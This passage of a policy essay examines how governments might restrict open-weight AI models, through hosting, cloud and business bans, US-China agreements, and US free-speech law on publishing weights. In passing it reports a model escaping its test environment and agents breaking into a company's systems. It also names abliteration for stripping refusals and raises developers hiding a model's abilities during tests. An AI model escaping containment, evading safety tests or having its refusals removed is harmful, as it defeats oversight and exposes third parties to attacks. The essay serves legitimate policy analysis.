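The original would remain available elsewhere. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, from China, and anyone can start a torrent, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA. Files from an unknown source might have been changed, but a downloader can check by comparing their fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, with that of the original. Removing a model from the main site therefore makes it less convenient to get but not much riskier for a careful user.

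Officials might instead leave the files up and require the developer or the site to check who downloads them. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to do this, and that this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse at home. Identity checks create a record of who has the files, but the record becomes incomplete as soon as one person passes them on.

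### Cloud providers

Few people own a machine that can run Kimi K3, so most who want to use it have to rent one. MacCarthy points out that an American ban could apply to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which dominate this business.

A cloud company that offers Kimi K3 on its own menu of models can remove it the same day. Finding a customer who rents empty machines and installs the weights privately is much harder. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the weights would barely fit in the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, though in practice the customer would need more. Plenty of ordinary customers rent that many. The company could search for the model's fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and a customer can encrypt the files. It could also check the identity of everyone who rents a large number of chips. That would deter some criminals, but the company still wouldn't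 know which model each customer runs.

The law is also unsettled. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the June letter treated access through an API as a release of the model, contrary to the Commerce Department's earlier position on cloud software. If the new view stands, the department could argue that an American cloud company exports a controlled model whenever a foreign customer uses it. Otherwise, it would need some other power to restrict that use. Either way, it would first have to end the exemption for published weights.

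The large American cloud providers would almost certainly comply with a clear rule. Providers in China or other countries beyond American reach wouldn't have to, and MacCarthy himself identifies offshore facilities as the real enforcement problem. Anyone who can afford the chips doesn't need a cloud provider.

### Business users

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, has argued that a government could keep companies from using or hosting models it had not approved. This is plausible because officials wouldn't have to search anybody's computers. A large company's auditors, lawyers, insurers or former employees might report it, and the savings from a cheap model are rarely worth the risk of a criminal investigation. The government can bar its suppliers from using a model, as the bills before Congress would, and it could use sanctions or the supply-chain power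 to extend the rule to other companies.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. But its view of where to act is similar to Khawam's, because it says that firms which provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. The two therefore disagree mostly about which law to use.

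Compliance would be worse among companies that don't know which models they are running. A dentist may buy scheduling software from a start-up that gets its language model from another supplier, which built it on Qwen. A workable rule would let the dentist rely on a written statement from the start-up and punish anyone who made a false statement. Employees could also run a small banned model on a laptop without telling anyone.

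A ban on business use can also harm security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company investigated with a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). A strict ban would have made using that model illegal. The China FIREWALL Act has an exception for security research, and any wider ban would need one too.

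### Private copies

A compressed copy of Kimi K3 fits on a two-terabyte drive. The police could find it only by searching the drive, and they would usually need some other reason to do that. Prosecutors would mostly add a possession charge after someone had been arrested for hacking. People with a career to lose might delete their copies, but somebody willing to risk prison for an attack on a hospital won't be deterred by a smaller penalty for possession.

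Copying undermines a ban less for the largest models, because someone with only a laptop can't run them at a useful speed. But that person can still pass the files on or rent more powerful machines later. Small models lack even that obstacle, because a laptop can run them.

A possession ban makes most sense for a tool that has no legitimate use. In February 2025 Britain's Home Office announced a plan to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children, with a sentence of up to five years. Even if the police catch only a few people, such a ban deprives the public of nothing useful. A ban on possessing Kimi K3 would criminalise researchers and programmers, and would still fail to catch most of the people it was meant for.

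### "Shared globally in minutes"

The usual objection to a ban is that it would come too late. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says, "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." He adds that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the files.

The largest models can take hours to download, but governments take longer to act. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to download over a 10-gigabit data-centre connection, 3 hours over a 1-gigabit line and 31 hours over a 100-megabit home connection. The order to Anthropic was unusually fast, and it still came three days after the models' release. If Anthropic had published the weights, even someone with an ordinary home connection could have downloaded a copy by then.

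Peng is right that nobody can get published weights back. According to Reddie, this is why the American control on weights exempted open models. But a publication ban takes effect before there is anything to copy, so the speed of copying is, if anything, a reason to decide early on a ban, not an argument against one.

MacCarthy's reply concerns models that are already public. He compares the objection to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns," and points out that gun bans have improved public safety anyway. Governments also forbid copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, although some people break those laws. He argues that a banned model would go underground and appeal to ordinary companies about as much as stolen credit cards do.

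Guns are a weak comparison because somebody has to make each one and carry it to the buyer, whereas a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. Copyright is a closer comparison, since films are also files. The law has never got rid of pirated films, but it stops most companies from selling them and makes them a little harder to find. A business ban could do the same for a model, and developers would have less reason to write software that makes it easy to run.

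Whether a ban on hosting reduces harm depends on who the attackers are. Suppose a foreign company has published a model as good as that of Alder, the imaginary developer, and the model raises the number of break-ins from 10 a month to 14. If one of the extra four comes from people who would give up when the usual sites and cloud providers turned them away, the ban prevents one break-in a month, which is still worthwhile. If all four come from an intelligence agency with its own chips, the ban prevents none.

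How much an imperfect ban helps also depends on whether the harm grows with the number of users. Each person who makes sexual images of children does further harm, so it helps to keep the tools away from casual users even if determined ones still get them. But one person could start a pandemic, so stopping only casual users may not prevent one. Hacking is somewhere in between, because many criminals do moderate damage and a few skilled groups can do a great deal. MacCarthy's reply therefore works well for widespread, low-skill misuse but poorly for the catastrophes people usually cite when calling for a ban.

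### What a business ban would miss

The table assumes that a government bans business use of a dangerous open model and that nearly all large companies at home obey.

| Threat | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| A company's AI agent damages another firm's systems by accident | Large, if the company switches to a safer model |
| A foreign developer has hidden a backdoor in the model | Large for companies that obey |
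| Criminals rent machines and use the model for hacking | Some, if they depend on a domestic cloud |
| A foreign state runs the model on its own chips | None |
| Somebody at home asks the model for help with a pathogen | Little, if the model runs on a machine they own |
| Somebody makes sexual images with a small model | Almost none |

MacCarthy notes that cybersecurity researchers saw Kimi K3 escape from its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. A rule that reaches only companies could prevent many such accidents, because companies are likely to run many more agents than hobbyists do.

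A rule for companies would do much less about deliberate misuse. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus for a global pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked, and the laboratory evidence suggests an answer alone may not help a beginner much. But if such an answer would help, the rule wouldn't protect against someone asking for it at home.

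A business ban therefore mainly protects customers and bystanders. A government that worries mostly about attackers has to stop the weights from being released, which it can do only where it has power over the developer.

### When the best open models are foreign

The main difficulty for the United States is models released abroad. Hedlin says most of the capable open models are Chinese, and lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as evidence. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights.

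If a country's own developers publish the best open models, a publication ban there delays attackers everywhere until somebody abroad catches up. Other countries get part of the benefit without passing a law.

If an equally good foreign model is already public, a ban only deprives domestic users of a model they might have preferred for its better safeguards. In 2026 an American ban would have blocked models such as Reflection's Beam, while attackers would have kept downloading GLM-5.3. Hedlin's warning against leaving open-weight releases to China is right as long as China keeps publishing them.

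The United States could instead ban businesses from using Chinese models. Brookings warns that such bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of America and have raised prices there. The comparison is too favorable to a ban on weights, because cars have to come through a port, whereas people could still download the weights. Law-abiding companies would pay for more expensive models while criminals used the cheaper Chinese ones.

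America also has some influence before a foreign model exists, because developers need chips to train it. According to an August 2026 essay in Just Security, export controls still impose real costs and delays on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI once open releases and fine-tuning have spread innovation around the world. Tighter chip controls might therefore delay or weaken the next Kimi model, but they can't make Moonshot keep the weights private.

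MacCarthy also suggests that the United States could require every model, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules before companies there may use it. This would influence Moonshot only if it earned money from American users. A developer that gives its weights away earns little from them directly, but the stricter terms in newer Chinese licences could bring in more money from American companies, which would give Chinese developers more to lose from such a rule.

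China is much better placed to restrict the supply of open weights, because it could refuse the export licences that its October draft would grant automatically. But refusing them would lose China foreign users and mostly protect foreigners, so it has little reason to do this unless it fears the models itself or gets something in return.

### What governments have agreed so far

MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China to address the foreign supply of models. He points out that American and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and online scams that target Americans. He thinks the two countries could also cooperate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so long as the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". Hedlin expects such talks to go better if America has leading open models of its own. Citing America's sharing of nuclear safety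 technology with the Soviet Union, Hedlin suggests sharing methods for making open models safer.

Trump and Xi took a small step in this direction when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. None of the announced outcomes mentions open weights. The dialogue's agenda is broad enough to include them, but neither side has to raise them. It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The channel could help both governments respond to an attack that used a published model, but it wouldn't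 prevent further releases.

The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on November 9, mentions open weights in one clause. In the text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove or get around safeguards. It names abliteration, a technique that removes a model's refusals by finding the part of its internal calculations that produces them and cancelling it out. The developers also agree that it is important to address this risk while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development".

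The clause doesn't limit what the signatories may publish or say how they should address the risk. They also promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth, which is a fair description where open weights are concerned.

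The declaration's signatories are as much of a problem as its wording. Nine governments signed, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Hugging Face. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did any of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. Hugging Face's signature could be useful if the group later wrote rules for model-sharing sites, but the declaration contains none.

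An agreement to delay releases could be fairly simple. The two governments might promise to hold back the weights of any model that passes an agreed test of hacking ability, for perhaps five months, while defenders in both countries use it. Many arms agreements need inspectors to find violations, but here a violation would be public on the internet. It would be harder to deal with a developer that hid its model's abilities during the test, or a government that let the weights out and blamed a thief.

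## Would American free-speech law allow a licence or a ban?

Any rule about releasing weights has to take effect before the upload, which raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Courts applying the First Amendment are strictest about prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. They presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the government can show otherwise.

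If publishing weights is speech, a licence requirement is a prior restraint. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, and the closest precedents concern computer code.

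### What courts have said about code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to show other scientists the source code (the form of a program that people write and read), a version of the program in English, and a paper about it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of the three. It later dropped this requirement for the paper.

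In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They found that source code is speech, even though it can be turned into a working program, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rule failed because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The third judge regarded exporting encryption code as conduct because he thought most people wanted the code for what it did, not to read.

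The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not cover all software, and it left open the status of machine-readable object code.

The opinion has no legal force today because the court withdrew it later in 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein kept challenging the looser rules until 2003.

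Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code, but might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech. A court then considers what the code does when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The encryption rules had just changed, so the Sixth Circuit returned the case to the lower court without applying this test to them.

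The government's best precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2001. A hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs so that people could copy the films. The studios sued under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. The judges agreed that the program was partly speech, but they compared it to a skeleton key and upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did and not what a reader could learn from it. They upheld the order even though hundreds of other websites had also posted DeCSS.

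*Junger* and *Corley* are still binding precedent, but only in their own parts of the country. Most of the leading American AI developers are in California, where neither decision binds the courts and where the *Bernstein* opinion would have applied.

### Are weights speech?

Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a trained programmer could follow it. By contrast, no person wrote Kimi K3's weights, and nobody can read them. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use weights to run a model, not to tell each other things, so weights resemble object code more than source code.

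One reply is that handing over the weights is the best way to explain a model. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because by that reasoning every object would be speech about itself.

Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as when somebody posts weights as a protest against regulation. A restriction on weights might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government couldn't ban a video game by calling it object code. In 2024 he thought this second exception mattered little, since most people used closed models or reached models through the cloud. It matters more now that many American companies run open models themselves, some for work that an API can't do.

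Researchers have a stronger claim than the padlock example suggests. They publish weights alongside their papers, and other researchers study and modify those weights and publish the results. Similar evidence about how cryptographers used source code persuaded the *Bernstein* judges. Several groups made free-speech arguments to NTIA for its 2024 study. One, the Abundance Institute, wrote that weights, like object code, "communicate information to a computer". That comparison may weaken the free-speech argument, because speech usually needs a human audience.

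In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues instead that a language model's weights are data, not instructions, and that the data represent a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection, much as editors choose articles, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated collection of other people's speech as expressive even when algorithms did the sorting. Paradis adds that speech need not be readable in its raw form, since nobody can read the surface of a music CD. He limits the argument to language models and would treat a protein-folding model like scientific data.

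The CD is a weak comparison because it plays the song that the musician recorded. Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that a language model can give answers its developer never thought of and would reject. Paradis is most convincing about rules aimed at a model's opinions. Rozenshtein and his co-authors agree that a law against AI systems criticising the government would be unconstitutional. But if a frontier model from Alder, the imaginary developer, can break into a hospital's network, that ability has little to do with any view Alder wanted to express. A court could well follow *Corley* and decide that weights are partly speech and that the outcome depends on why the government wants to restrict them.

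### How closely a court would examine the rule

| What the court finds | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Publishing weights isn't speech | The rule has a reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| It is speech, and the rule targets what the model does | The harm is real, the aim is important and has nothing to do with suppressing ideas, and the rule restricts little more speech than necessary |
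| It is speech, and the rule targets its content | The aim is compelling and the rule is narrowly tailored to it |

Lawyers call the second standard intermediate scrutiny and the third strict scrutiny. Laws often survive intermediate scrutiny but seldom survive strict scrutiny, although Paradis notes that some national security laws have.

A rule based on hacking tests has a good chance of getting intermediate scrutiny, because a model that breaks into a network acts directly on machines. That argument is harder to make for a rule based on biology tests. In *Corley* the judges contrasted code, which can take effect at the click of a mouse, with a recipe, which does nothing until a person understands it and acts on it. A model that explains how to grow a virus is closer to the recipe. The Lawfare article's argument would still support a rule against such a model, partly because courts have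 long allowed limits on speech that is part of a crime or that materially helps foreign terrorists.

The evidence for a hacking rule is also stronger. If a judge asked for proof that the harm was real, the government could cite the tests on simulated networks, but it would have much less evidence for a biology rule.

A requirement to submit every model trained on pathogen data looks like a rule about content because it singles out a subject. Officials could make it look less like one by using the subject only to decide which models to test, and by restricting a model only if it does something dangerous in the test.

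There is also a very narrow national security exception for prior restraints. The government must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. It didn't try to argue this in *Bernstein*. It would struggle to do so for most open models, because the damage would depend on what unknown people later did with them.

Judges don't always accept the government's word on security either. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, a federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations, and that there was no credible threat to justify the label. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, takes the ruling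 as a warning about flimsy security claims and officials' hostile posts on social media. The case wasn't about model weights, but a developer refused a licence after criticising the government could make a similar argument, even if its weights didn't count as speech.

### Designing a licence as if weights were speech

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. That is sensible, because Congress would probably have to write the law before the courts settled the question. If Congress left the protections out, courts that later decided weights were speech could strike down the whole system.

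The classic list of such protections comes from a case about film censorship. A Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who would have approved it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) overturned his conviction. It held that a state may require people to submit films in advance only under these conditions:

1. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court to stop the film.
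2. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.
3. The censor must prove that the film is not protected speech.

The court had reason to distrust the censors, since Maryland's highest court had overruled them in every reported case. One film's distributor had needed six months to win. If Alder's case took that long, a rival could publish an equally capable model before Alder won.

The U.S. Supreme Court (1968) rejected a Chicago system that gave censors 50 to 57 days for their part of the process and did not guarantee a prompt ruling from a judge. A two-month review of Alder's model would take longer. However, *Freedman* allows time limits to vary between industries and suggests that distributors submit films well before the opening date. Alder could likewise submit its model while still preparing the release.

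The third condition conflicts with the safety case that Özcan and colleagues recommend, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The law could instead require Alder to hand over its test results and require the agency to prove that the model exceeds a published danger threshold.

Mistakes also matter more for weights than for films, because the state can stop later showings of a film if a court takes too long, but it can't take back an upload. *Freedman* allows a brief hold while a court decides, so a licensing law should keep the weights private until the first ruling and set a deadline for it.

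A licence that depends only on what a model does might not need the full *Freedman* procedure. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in Chicago's parks didn't need it because the permits didn't depend on the content of the events. The system still needed clear standards and effective review by a court. Even if weights aren't speech, developers have a constitutional right to due process, so the law must define clearly what it forbids.

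### Which rule is most exposed?

| Rule | Main objection if weights are speech | What would help the government |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | It makes developers disclose information, perhaps including their names | A short factual form that takes effect on receipt |
| Review | Officials decide who may publish | Clear standards, a deadline and prompt court review |
| Domestic-only release | It cuts publishers off from readers abroad and limits sharing at home | Evidence that the weights would stay in the country |
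| Ban on publication | It stops every release in the class | A test based on what models do, and an end date |

Registration is the safest of the four because officials can't refuse a release. But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. Courts used to be lenient about laws requiring businesses to disclose facts. In the Lawfare essay *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain that this leniency has become less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services. They expect California's AI transparency rules to be an early test. A confidential filing is probably easier to defend than a compulsory public statement, though requiring the publisher's name could still conflict with the right to speak anonymously.

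A domestic-only rule would not be exempt from the First Amendment just because it concerns exports. The *Bernstein* judges wrote that losing a foreign audience burdens the speaker, and that a rule against posting code where foreigners can see it restricts speech at home too. The government would also have to show that the rule works, which would be hard if thousands of people held the weights.

A ban written into law gives officials no discretion over individual models, and *Corley* suggests that it could survive if it targeted a dangerous function. But a court would ask whether the ban restricted more than necessary, and delaying release by a few months might be enough where the danger is hacking. xAI's July 2026 challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make clothed people in pictures appear naked, may show how judges treat broad bans on AI tools. In *strict scrutiny*,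 a series of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis describe that law as badly drafted and far too broad.

If the US banned Chinese models, Moonshot probably couldn't rely on the First Amendment because it is a foreign company abroad, but its American users might be able to. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including an AI model.

A review that leaves the decision to officials' judgement, as the encryption licences did, is the most vulnerable of these rules to a free-speech challenge. If weights are speech, a court could strike down the review because of that discretion, even where Congress could lawfully forbid the same release outright. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would have the same weakness if officials used it to stop an upload. Congress could fix a review by adding standards, deadlines and access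 to a court. A permanent ban would be harder to save, because no procedure would reduce the amount of publishing it prevents.
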